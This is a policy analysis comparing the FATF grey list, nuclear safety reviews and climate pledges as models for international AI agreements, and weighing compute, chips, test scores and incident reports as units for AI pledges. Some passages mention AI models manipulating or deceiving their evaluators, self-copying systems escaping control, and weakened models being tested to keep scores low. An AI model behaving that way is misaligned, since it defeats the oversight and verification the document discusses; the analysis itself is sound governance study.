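The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, fights money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. But it has changed national laws faster than almost any other international body, and its record has interested people who work on AI. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, for example, Var Shankar proposed it as a model for the G7's work on AI.

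Assessors visit each country about once a decade. They rate its laws against each recommendation on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and separately rate how well the system works in practice. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for public listing but first has some time to improve. Countries that still fall short go on the "grey list" if they promise to fix the problems, or on a black list if they do not cooperate.

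Grey-listing puts pressure on countries through banks, although it does not itself restrict any transaction. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers, so banks want a simple way to tell which countries are risky. They may delay payments to a listed country, charge more or close accounts. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. It works only if the body that makes the list is a credible judge of national policy and the listed countries are competing for investment.

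The effect on legislation looks large. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009 and more than 100 had them about six years later. Nearly all listed countries had adopted such a law within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over the same length of time. In some countries, banks lobbied for tighter regulation because they wanted their government off the list.

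Selection bias is a smaller worry here than in von Stein's study of the International Monetary Fund, where countries reformed before they signed, because the FATF lists countries whose laws are weak. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of the others did. The listed group then overtook the rest. Germany and Brazil, which never faced listing, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than many poorer countries that faced it.

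It is less certain that listing costs a country money. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, combined a statistical model of financial flows with a search for sudden changes on the date of publication. They estimate that inflows of bank money and capital fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss comes back after the country leaves the list. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall. Other estimates are close to zero. Morse's result for lending by foreign banks came from the ten countries with complete data. Across all 47 listed countries, the estimated fall shrinks to about 2 per cent and could be due to chance. One explanation for the low estimates is that banks have less need of the FATF's list because they also use other lists and buy detailed information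 about individual clients. Governments nevertheless seem to fear the list, and that fear may be enough to make them change their laws.

Countries can change their laws without reducing crime. According to *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (2024), 96 per cent of states fully or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. But field experiments and leaked documents show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries are among the worst offenders. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern financial flows and do not show that money laundering has fallen. A fall would be hard to detect, since GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* puts the amount laundered each year at anywhere from $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion.

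The FATF has had much less influence on the United States, which has never been on its grey list. Its assessors complained in 2016 that people could set up American companies without disclosing who owned them. Congress passed a disclosure law, which took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it. The New York City Bar Association (2024) noted that the FATF was still criticising the country for not fully meeting its recommendation on customer checks, partly because no regulation covered investment advisers.

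Small and poor countries have borne most of the harm. Morse described Caribbean countries where several international banks used to operate and only one remains, and said that Vanuatu and Nauru lost all access to foreign banks for a while. Anti-money-laundering rules are only part of the reason. But once banks decide that a country is not worth serving and leave, the FATF cannot order them to return.

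### Reviewing a hazardous technology

The Convention on Nuclear Safety deals with a problem closer to AI's, because each government regulates a dangerous technology at home but an accident could harm its neighbours. It has been in force since 1996 and covers civilian power plants. Every three years each party writes a report on its plants and its regulator, answers written questions from the others and defends the report in a closed meeting. The obligations are general, and there are no penalties. The United States and China both take part, so both governments can accept foreign questions about a hazardous industry, at least when the questions are polite and military facilities are excluded.

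Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to measure whether these reviews prevent them, but the Japanese case is discouraging. Japan had been through four rounds of review before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. On a separate mission in 2007, experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency had advised Japan to clarify the division of work between its two nuclear safety bodies. Japan replaced the two bodies with a single independent regulator only after the accident. An inquiry by the Japanese parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. A review that starts from the government's own report is poorly suited to uncovering that kind of collusion.

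Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required countries to upgrade their older plants. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed it. Even after a disaster, the parties would not add such a demanding standard to a treaty built around countries questioning each other, and in 2015 they settled for a nonbinding declaration.

American nuclear companies did more after their own accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates every plant. The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives of the other companies do, and a poor rating can raise the plant's insurance premium. Each company has a strong reason to press weak performers to improve, because another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. The institute's experience suggests that peer review can work without publicity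 if the peers have something to lose and can penalize poor performance. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut a plant down.

The Nuclear Security Summits came closest to pledge-and-review. President Obama hosted the first in 2010, with 47 countries, and three more followed by 2016. They were meant to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a nuclear bomb. Leaders brought pledges their own governments had chosen and reported at the next summit on what they had done. Diplomats called these pledges "house gifts". Groups of countries that wanted to go further signed joint pledges, or "gift baskets".

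In 2016 the White House reported that governments had carried out nearly three quarters of the more than 260 national pledges they had made at the first three Nuclear Security Summits. That proves little by itself, because governments chose their own pledges, but some of the pledges were substantial. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, days before the second summit. The United States helped by supplying a new research facility and replacement fuel. A pledge to remove uranium is also easy to check, since it only requires confirming that the material is gone.

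The summits depended heavily on the attention of heads of government. Leaders did not want to meet the American president with nothing to offer, and officials used the summit deadlines to push through decisions that ministries had put off for years. The pledges dealt mostly with civilian material. The hardest part was military material, which makes up more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable stock, and the summits left it largely alone. Russia did not attend the 2016 summit, which was the last. By 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which ranks countries on nuclear security, judged that conditions were getting worse.

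### What foreign criticism does to public opinion

Reputational enforcement is supposed to work partly through voters. Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, using a 2018 experiment with 2,884 adults in the United States. Participants were asked to imagine that their country had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Each participant read that the government had since passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, or laws that would cut them by the full 25 per cent. A random half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

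| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered a lot when the government had done part of what it promised and hardly at all otherwise. Tingley and Tomz had expected this because most people already disapprove of a government that does nothing, and a government that has kept its word can say so, but people have mixed feelings about partial compliance and are open to persuasion. Without criticism, the government would gain 9 points of approval by moving from partial to full compliance. If foreigners criticised it only when it fell short, it would gain about 30 points.

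The small drop in the last row may be the most important result for pledge-and-review. Approval fell by only 3 points when participants read that foreign governments had criticised the United States for doing too little even though it had kept its pledge. Tingley and Tomz did not test a government that promised 5 per cent and delivered 5 per cent, but it could probably also defend itself by saying that it had kept its pledge. Shaming would then help to hold governments to their pledges but do little to make the pledges larger, like the fines in the experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues.

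Three follow-up experiments used a 5 per cent cut as the main case. The damage from criticism shrank from 22 points to 8 when the government apologised and promised to do better, but only to 16 when it told foreigners to stop meddling. In January 2021 another 2,878 people read criticism from American allies, from other countries or from both, and the source made no clear difference. Criticism lowered approval of the 5 per cent cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

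These figures are upper limits in one sense, because every participant in the shaming groups read the criticism, whereas real voters may never hear about a review session in Geneva or Bonn. The experiment also made the government's shortfall unusually hard to dispute, because participants read that experts agreed on how far the new laws would cut emissions.

A pledge may influence opinion before anyone criticises it. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports earlier survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls in scenarios where the country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its commitments were voluntary.

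People who attend climate negotiations are fairly optimistic about shaming. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* summarises a survey by Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for the UN climate conferences. Some 77 per cent supported using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected this to have a substantial effect. The 2023 article itself reports that respondents expected shaming to work best in countries with good political institutions, a public that already worries about the climate, and ambitious, credible pledges. If so, shaming would have most effect on the countries that need it least. Many of the respondents also take part in the process they were judging.

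Terman is the main sceptic of shaming. In her work on human rights, as Tingley and Tomz describe it, people often take foreign condemnation as an attack on their country's status. Leaders can exploit that reaction, and some respond by repeating the violation. Tingley and Tomz found no such backlash over climate policy among Americans in general. But their study did not name the "countries that were not US allies", and participants might have reacted differently to criticism from China. The effect of shaming may also depend on the issue. In a survey experiment about a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons, praise from other countries made people more willing to join, but shaming did not.

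### Would the same pressure work on the United States and China?

The regimes that changed behaviour most had clear standards. An FATF assessor can check whether a country has made terrorist financing a crime, because the recommendations specify what the law must cover. An AI reviewer could check just as easily whether a country requires developers to report incidents or has an agency that tests models. It is much harder to judge whether the country's developers have shown any restraint, and if each government writes its own pledge, the reviewer has no common rule to apply. Criticism would therefore probably push Washington and Beijing towards passing laws and creating agencies, but the FATF's experience with banks suggests that developers' conduct may lag far behind.

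Neither the United States nor China would easily accept the other as a reviewer. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each regards the other as the problem. An essay on the website China-US Focus describes a widespread view in China that the American-led framework for AI is an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Each government could therefore dismiss the other's criticism as rivalry, and Terman expects shaming to fail in that situation.

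Specialists from other countries would have a better chance. The United States and China are both full members of the FATF, and both have let its assessors examine and rate them. But they help write the FATF's rules, and neither expected the other to gain much from the findings. Criticism from close allies might influence Washington most, but Terman and Voeten's results suggest that allies would rather not offer it.

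American voters would probably be receptive. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent of American adults, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Climate policy has a narrower base of support. But supporting rules in general does not enable voters to recognise a bad pledge. To have the effect that Tingley and Tomz measured, a review would have to show voters that the government had delivered less than it promised, in terms that companies and officials could not easily dispute.

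The Chinese public is a less likely source of pressure. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. People in China cannot vote out the government, which also controls how the press reports foreign criticism. Tingley and Tomz leave open whether shaming could work in autocracies. The domestic audience that matters in Beijing is party leaders, ministries and senior scientists. A technical report might still influence them by giving them new information about their own companies, though publishing it might make them more defensive.

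The hardest condition to meet is a material penalty. Lagarda and Verastegui find that grey-listing mainly hurts emerging and developing economies, especially those open to trade and foreign capital. The United States and China are too large for most other countries to cut off. For an AI grey list to work, investors would have to avoid some of the companies they most want to own. American export controls also already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so China has less access left to lose. The list would have the least effect on these two countries, which have the most AI development to restrain, and more effect on a smaller country that wanted foreign companies to build data centres there.

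### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, believes a similar mechanism could still work for AI. In May 2026, she proposed in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that governments agree on broad norms and turn them into tests of results, because detailed technical rules would be obsolete within months. Panels of public and private experts would assess both companies and states. Those that passed would gain trust and market access, while those that failed would face rising costs. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential but not sufficient, and wants a larger coalition such as the G20 to sustain the pressure.

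In her September article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) responds to the objection that the two countries do not trust each other. She argues that they need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves or helping someone make a biological weapon. They should agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if a sign appears while safeguards are lagging. She suggests watching how much AI research AI systems carry out on their own, how often models try to manipulate their tests, and whether a developer's use of chips rises unusually fast. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is in each country's interest.

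Her approach avoids some of the problems with shaming, because it doesn't require either government to respect the other's opinion or either public to care. Agreeing on warning signs in advance also gives reviewers the clear standard that a self-set pledge lacks. But an agreed line would not by itself solve the problem of the unknown threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Players there respected a known threshold because crossing it brought a large and certain loss. Crossing a line that two governments have merely agreed on brings no loss unless one of them, or somebody else, imposes it.

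Her condition for compliance is easy to write down. Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating, the other side detects it with probability *p*, and detection brings a loss of *L*. If the cheat keeps its gain either way, compliance pays only when

*pL* > *G*.

With an even chance of detection, the loss has to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. If the other side detects the cheating early enough to wipe out the gain, the condition becomes *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, and at even odds the loss only has to exceed the gain. Early detection therefore makes cheating less likely to succeed and reduces the penalty needed to deter it.

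For a country facing the FATF, *G* is small. It is the trouble saved by not passing a law, and the prospect of losing even 1 per cent of quarterly GDP can easily outweigh it. For a government that expects advanced AI to decide its military and economic position, *G* could be enormous, and no market penalty that a G20 coalition could plausibly agree on would match it. The coalition would also be trying to discipline its own two largest members. Wagman's experience is most persuasive for states outside the leading pair, where the balance between *G* and *L* looks more like the one she knows.

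The warning signs also differ in how easily a rival could see them, and *p* is lowest for those that reveal the most about the danger. A foreign government might notice a very large new data centre or an unusual purchase of chips, but it could not tell from outside how much of a laboratory's research its models were doing, or whether they had tried to deceive their evaluators. Wagman acknowledges that placing independent evaluators inside companies, as the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested, would not by itself reassure a strategic rival.

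Thorbecke would settle for less at first. She wants each side to learn enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about those fears, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She also wants the talks kept separate from the trade dispute. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the two governments began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, so this looks achievable. Regular reports on the warning signs could start there as a procedural duty, with each government choosing what else to pledge. But the governments would have to negotiate the rule on when to stop, because a rule that each set for itself could be as loose as a self-set limit on compute.

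## What an AI pledge would be measured in

Critics can show that one government has promised less than another only if they can measure both promises in the same unit. Climate negotiators convert methane and other greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on how much each gas warms the planet, and a tonne has the same effect whichever country emits it. Climate pledges are still hard to compare, and AI has no common unit.

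### Why tonnes were not enough

Governments' first pledges under the Paris Agreement took many forms, as Aldy and Pizer noted in *The Road to Paris and Beyond* (2015). Some promised to cut emissions by a set percentage from their 1990 or 2005 level. Others set an intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of GDP and lets the total rise if the economy grows fast enough. Others promised a cut from what they expected to emit without any climate policy, or set goals for renewable power or new forests.

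Aldy, Pizer and colleagues (2016), in *Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement*, ran the pledges through four computer models of energy and the economy in order to express them all in the same terms. One of the models gave these changes in average yearly emissions for 2025 to 2030:

| Party | Compared with 1990 | Compared with 2005 | Compared with a forecast without the pledge |
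|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −35% | −30% | −32% |
| Russia | −29% | +12% | −9% |
| United States | −18% | −30% | −35% |
| Japan | −13% | −21% | −20% |
| China | +338% | +109% | −4% |
| India | +389% | +206% | 0% |

The EU's pledge looks almost twice as large as the American one when measured against 1990 emissions. The two are equal against 2005 emissions, and the American pledge is slightly larger against the forecast. Russia ranks second in the first column mainly because its economy collapsed after 1990. Its pledge allowed emissions to rise from their 2005 level. China's pledge was about as demanding as the American one when measured by emissions intensity.

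Aldy and his co-authors want a measure to be comprehensive, easy to check and applicable to every country, but find that no single measure is all three. Anyone can check a cut from a base year, but it mixes a government's effort with economic luck. A cut from a forecast captures effort better, but it depends on the forecast. Across the four models, China's cut ranges from 4 to 20 per cent, and the carbon price needed to achieve it ranges from $1 to $33 a tonne. Cost is just as hard to measure. In one model, Japan needed a carbon price of $283 a tonne, far above the American or European price, although it was cutting a smaller share of its emissions. In another model, Japan's price was $43.

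This disagreement is all about baselines and forecasts, since everyone accepts the tonne as the unit for emissions. Reviewers of AI pledges would face the same disagreement and would also have to choose a unit.

### Training compute

Training compute is the most popular candidate because lawmakers already use it. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* set the line for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26. New York amended its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Thresholds suggested for an international treaty go as low as 10^21 and as high as 10^25, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

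The three laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. None of them forbids training runs above its threshold. A developer loses little by crossing a reporting threshold, so it has little reason to disguise its compute. If a state pledged 10^26 operations as a ceiling, its developers would have a much stronger reason to do so.

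A pledge measured in computation also needs a rule for what to count. The Californian and New York laws count the original training run plus any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include this later work, or inference, the computation used to run a finished model. Two countries that count differently could both pledge a ceiling of 10^26 operations and permit quite different models.

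A developer knows its own training compute, but a foreign government would have to estimate it:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training.

Suppose a satellite image and some purchase records show that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If a training run there lasted 50 days at 20 per cent of capacity, it used about 9 × 10^25 operations. If it lasted 150 days at 50 per cent, it used about 6.5 × 10^26. A rival government that counted the chips correctly still couldn't tell whether the run had crossed a threshold of 10^26 operations.

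A developer could also stay under a ceiling by changing its methods, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Distributed training splits one large run across several smaller clusters, each of which might escape monitoring. Inference scaling makes a finished model more capable without further training by giving it more computation to work through each problem.

The worst defect of compute as a unit is that it goes out of date quickly. Researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, and estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a 2- to 6-fold improvement each year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate by comparing the training compute of models that reached the same measured capability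 at different dates. Its median is about 10-fold a year, but individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations do the work of 10^26 | Fall over a five-year pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 32-fold |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 243-fold |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 100,000-fold |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 780 million-fold |

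The fastest rate is unlikely to last a full five-year Paris-style cycle, but even at 3-fold a year, a fixed ceiling would permit far more capable models at the end of the cycle than at the start. Governments could lower the ceiling on a schedule if they knew the rate. But if they assumed 3-fold a year and the true rate was 10-fold, the ceiling would be about 11 times too high after two years.

The price of running models has fallen quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests fell 13-fold each year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a capability is new, and about 5-fold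 a year after two years. These are prices for users, and they reflect competition and profit margins as well as better technology, so a government can't use them to work out how much to lower a training ceiling. But they suggest that a capability that only a few wealthy developers have when governments sign a pledge may be cheap for everyone before the pledge expires.

### Chips and power

A chip count measures how much training a country could do, whatever it has done so far. Outsiders can estimate a country's stock because chips are physical objects, a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of them sit in large data centres. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes those figures,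 estimates in *Our latest work* that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Barnett warns that smuggled chips leave no formal records and that governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspection. A pledge would also need a rule on whether chips that a company rents abroad count towards the host country or the company's home country.

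The number of chips is an incomplete measure of how much they can do. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, grew by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips were faster. Computing power is an incomplete measure too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents are limited by a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, as well as by its speed.

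A state that capped its number of chips could still increase its computing power by buying better ones. A cap on electricity use has the same loophole, because newer chips do more computation per unit of power, though rivals could observe electricity use more easily. Both measures would become outdated more slowly than training compute, but neither distinguishes a data centre that trains new models from one that runs existing models for customers.

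### Test scores

A pledge could instead limit what models can do, which is closer to what governments worry about. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. If the trend continued, a state's pledge that month to allow no model above 188 would have restrained nobody for about a year.

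Epoch AI also switched the index to a new statistical method that same month, so a treaty that used the index would have to specify a version or accept that a private research group could alter every state's pledge. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

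Anyone with access to a model can test it, so outsiders can check scores for public models but not for secret ones. Results depend on the tester's effort and the wording of the questions. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. A low score would therefore be good evidence of safety if the developer was trying to get a high one. If a pledge capped scores, however, the developer would want a low score and could test a weakened version of the model or give it poor instructions.

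Another problem is that a developer gets a score only after it has trained the model, when the state may already have broken its pledge. Deleting the model would not fully repair the breach because, as Barnett points out, the state may be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remain.

### Safeguards, spending, outside tests and incidents

The remaining units measure what developers do about risk. Required safeguards are the easiest to observe, since anyone can read a law. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. But each developer sets its own threshold for a dangerous capability, so two companies can comply while accepting very different risks. A country that counted its safeguards would get the same credit for both. Although the wording of such a law can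 stay current for years, a safeguard that contains this year's models may not contain next year's. Both state laws also define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue would be exempt from the framework requirement however powerful its models were.

Spending on safety research can at least be added up, but only the company's accountants can see it, and they have to decide what counts. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and sales, and a company could double its safety budget by reclassifying that team's work as safety research. A spending pledge also becomes outdated as the industry grows. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. At that rate, if Anthropic doubled its safety spending in a year, it would still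 halve relative to computing spending.

The share of models that outsiders test is in some ways a better unit, because it stays meaningful as compute gets cheaper. When large developers in California and New York release a new frontier model, they must already disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But it is hard to define what counts as a model and what counts as a test. Developers could raise the share by releasing several minor versions and having a friendly evaluator test each for an afternoon. They could also leave out their strongest system by keeping it in-house, because the duty to publish a report applies when a developer makes a model available to others. For models used internally, large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments.

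Reported incidents are the hardest of these units to interpret. A rise in reports might mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more honest. A government that pledged fewer incidents would also give its developers a reason to stop looking for them. The legal definitions are narrow too. Under both the California and New York laws, stealing a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The public cannot see the reports. From 2028, New York will publish only anonymised totals, so a foreign reviewer could learn how many incidents the state had reviewed but not which developers had them.

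### Three pledges in several orders

Suppose three states make two-year pledges. State A promises to allow no training run above 10^27 operations, when its largest so far used 2 × 10^26. State B promises that outsiders will test all ten of the frontier models its developers release each year, up from five. State C promises to double the $200 million a year that its developers spend on safety research.

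A reviewer could compare the pledges with current practice, or with what developers had planned for the end of the two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a recent growth rate of 5-fold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Suppose A's developers planned to increase their largest run at that rate, which would take it to 5 × 10^27 operations. B's developers had already arranged outside tests for nine of their ten models, and C's had already budgeted $250 million. Suppose also that each outside test costs $20 million and counts as safety spending, and that A's developers would lose $1 billion a year in profit by giving up the larger run.

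| Measure | Baseline | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in largest training run | Current practice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut in largest training run | Developers' plans | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Extra models tested each year | Current practice | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Extra models tested each year | Developers' plans | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra safety spending each year | Current practice | 0 | $100 million | $200 million |
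| Extra safety spending each year | Developers' plans | 0 | $20 million | $150 million |
| Total cost to developers each year | Current practice | 0 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total cost to developers each year | Developers' plans | $1 billion | $20 million | $150 million |

Each state ranks first on the measure that matches its own pledge, though A does so only if the reviewer accepts its developers' plans as the baseline. Total cost is the only measure that applies to all three. The ranking is C, B, A if total cost is measured against current practice, and A, C, B if it is measured against developers' plans.

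A's rank depends on a forecast, as China's did in the climate models. If A's developers had only doubled their largest training run each year, perhaps because they couldn't buy enough chips, they would have reached 8 × 10^26 operations. That is below the ceiling, so the pledge would not have restricted them, and A would drop from first place to last.

A's ceiling also doesn't stop its models from improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, a run at the ceiling after two years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^29 operations using today's methods, which is 500 times the compute of A's largest run so far. A reviewer who cared only about the models' capabilities might reasonably conclude that none of the three states had shown much restraint.

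### What a common template could fix

Common reporting templates are the obvious remedy, but they can achieve little if they standardise the wrong things, as California's law shows. Its opening findings describe developers' reports as inconsistent and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The items that every developer must publish in the same way include the model's release date, languages and intended uses. But the summaries of catastrophic risk, which matter far more, follow each developer's own framework and thresholds.

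A more useful template would require quantities before conclusions. Developers would report the number of operations they used in the main training run and afterwards, the chips and hours involved, and every model above a set size, including those in internal use. They would also report which version outside testers received, for how long and with what access. Each government would file its developers' plans along with its pledge. Both American laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and much of this information would qualify for redaction.

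*Transparency, Policy Surveillance, and the Comparison of Mitigation Efforts* (Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto, 2016) recommends using several measures to compare countries' climate efforts, much as economists use several statistics to judge the health of an economy. This approach would also work for some AI comparisons. If a state's largest training run kept growing while the share of its models that outsiders tested fell, reviewers could see, without a single score, that the state was becoming less careful. They could also compare two states that had made the same kind of pledge.

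Even with templates, reviewers could not say how many outside tests equal a tenfold cut in compute, because there is no accepted model for converting a test, a safeguard or a dollar of research into a reduction in risk. Climate reviewers can convert most pledges into tonnes of emissions, and their models still disagreed by a factor of five about China's cut. For AI pledges of different kinds, a template would mostly expose the lack of a common measure, but reviewers would at least notice if a government chose the measure that flattered it most.

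Drafters could reduce the problem by prescribing the form of the pledge and leaving the numbers to each state. They might require every state to include a ceiling on training compute, counted by a common rule, and the share of models above an agreed size that outsiders will test. A state could still choose a ceiling too high to constrain its developers, but its rivals could compare that ceiling directly with their own. Governments would lose the freedom to choose what kind of promise to make, which the Paris Agreement largely gave them.

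## The missing collective goal and what a stocktake could assess

If governments set a common form for AI pledges, reviewers could compare one state with another but couldn't tell whether the pledges together were enough. A climate stocktake can assess this because scientists can convert the temperature goal into an amount of carbon dioxide and compare it with the total that countries plan to emit.

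### From a temperature to a gap

Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a *remaining carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculate the budget for 1.5°C. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24°C on average over 2016 to 2025. Other gases and particles will probably add 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, so the budget is

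0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes.

That budget starts from the middle of the ten-year period. Emissions had used 213 billion tonnes of it by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar effects use up about 7 billion more. These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes. The published estimate for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C is 130 billion.

The next step is to turn the budget into an emissions path. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last just over three years. If emissions instead fell to zero in a straight line, they would average half the starting rate, so the budget would last twice as long. The Global Carbon Project publishes its own budgets, which allow the same calculation for higher temperature limits.

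| Limit and source | Budget from January 2026 (billion tonnes) | Lasts at 2025 emissions | Straight line reaches zero in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues | 130 | 3 years | 2032 |
| 1.5°C, Global Carbon Project | 170 | 4 years | 2034 |
| 1.7°C, Global Carbon Project | 525 | 12 years | 2051 |
| 2°C, Global Carbon Project | 1,055 | 25 years | 2076 |

These budgets are much less exact than they look. According to Forster and colleagues, success or failure in cutting other gases could change them by about 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the whole budget for 1.5°C. For an 83 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, the budget is only 30 billion tonnes. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports that the estimate for an even chance was unchanged from a year earlier, at 130 billion tonnes, even though the world had since emitted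 42 billion tonnes, because scientists had found less human-caused warming than they expected.

UNEP calculates the gap from all greenhouse gases. Its path back to 1.5°C requires a 45 per cent cut, which would bring yearly emissions down to about 32 billion tonnes by 2035, while the pledges would at best bring them down to about 50 billion. UNEP's own figure for the gap, in a summary that Desdemona Despair reproduces, is 16 billion tonnes. The gap is 6 billion against a path that keeps warming below 2°C, and it would have been 25 billion against the path UNEP used last year. Governments can argue about which path to use, but they can calculate the gap for any of them.

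### Why AI risk does not add up the same way

Economists call climate change a *summation* problem, because the damage depends on countries' total emissions. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other kinds. On a low-lying island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest part, so protection depends on the *weakest link*. When several gun crews fire at one incoming missile, only the *best shot* matters. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett, whose pledge experiments with Dannenberg appear above, applied these ideas to international problems. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because one country where the virus still circulated could reinfect all the others. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem.

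AI safety includes problems of all three kinds. Everyday harms such as fraud roughly add up across countries. Research is closer to best-shot, since one laboratory can find a reliable way to monitor models and share it with everyone. Preventing a catastrophe is often a weakest-link problem. If the danger comes from the world's most capable system, it depends on the least restrained developer, however careful the others are.

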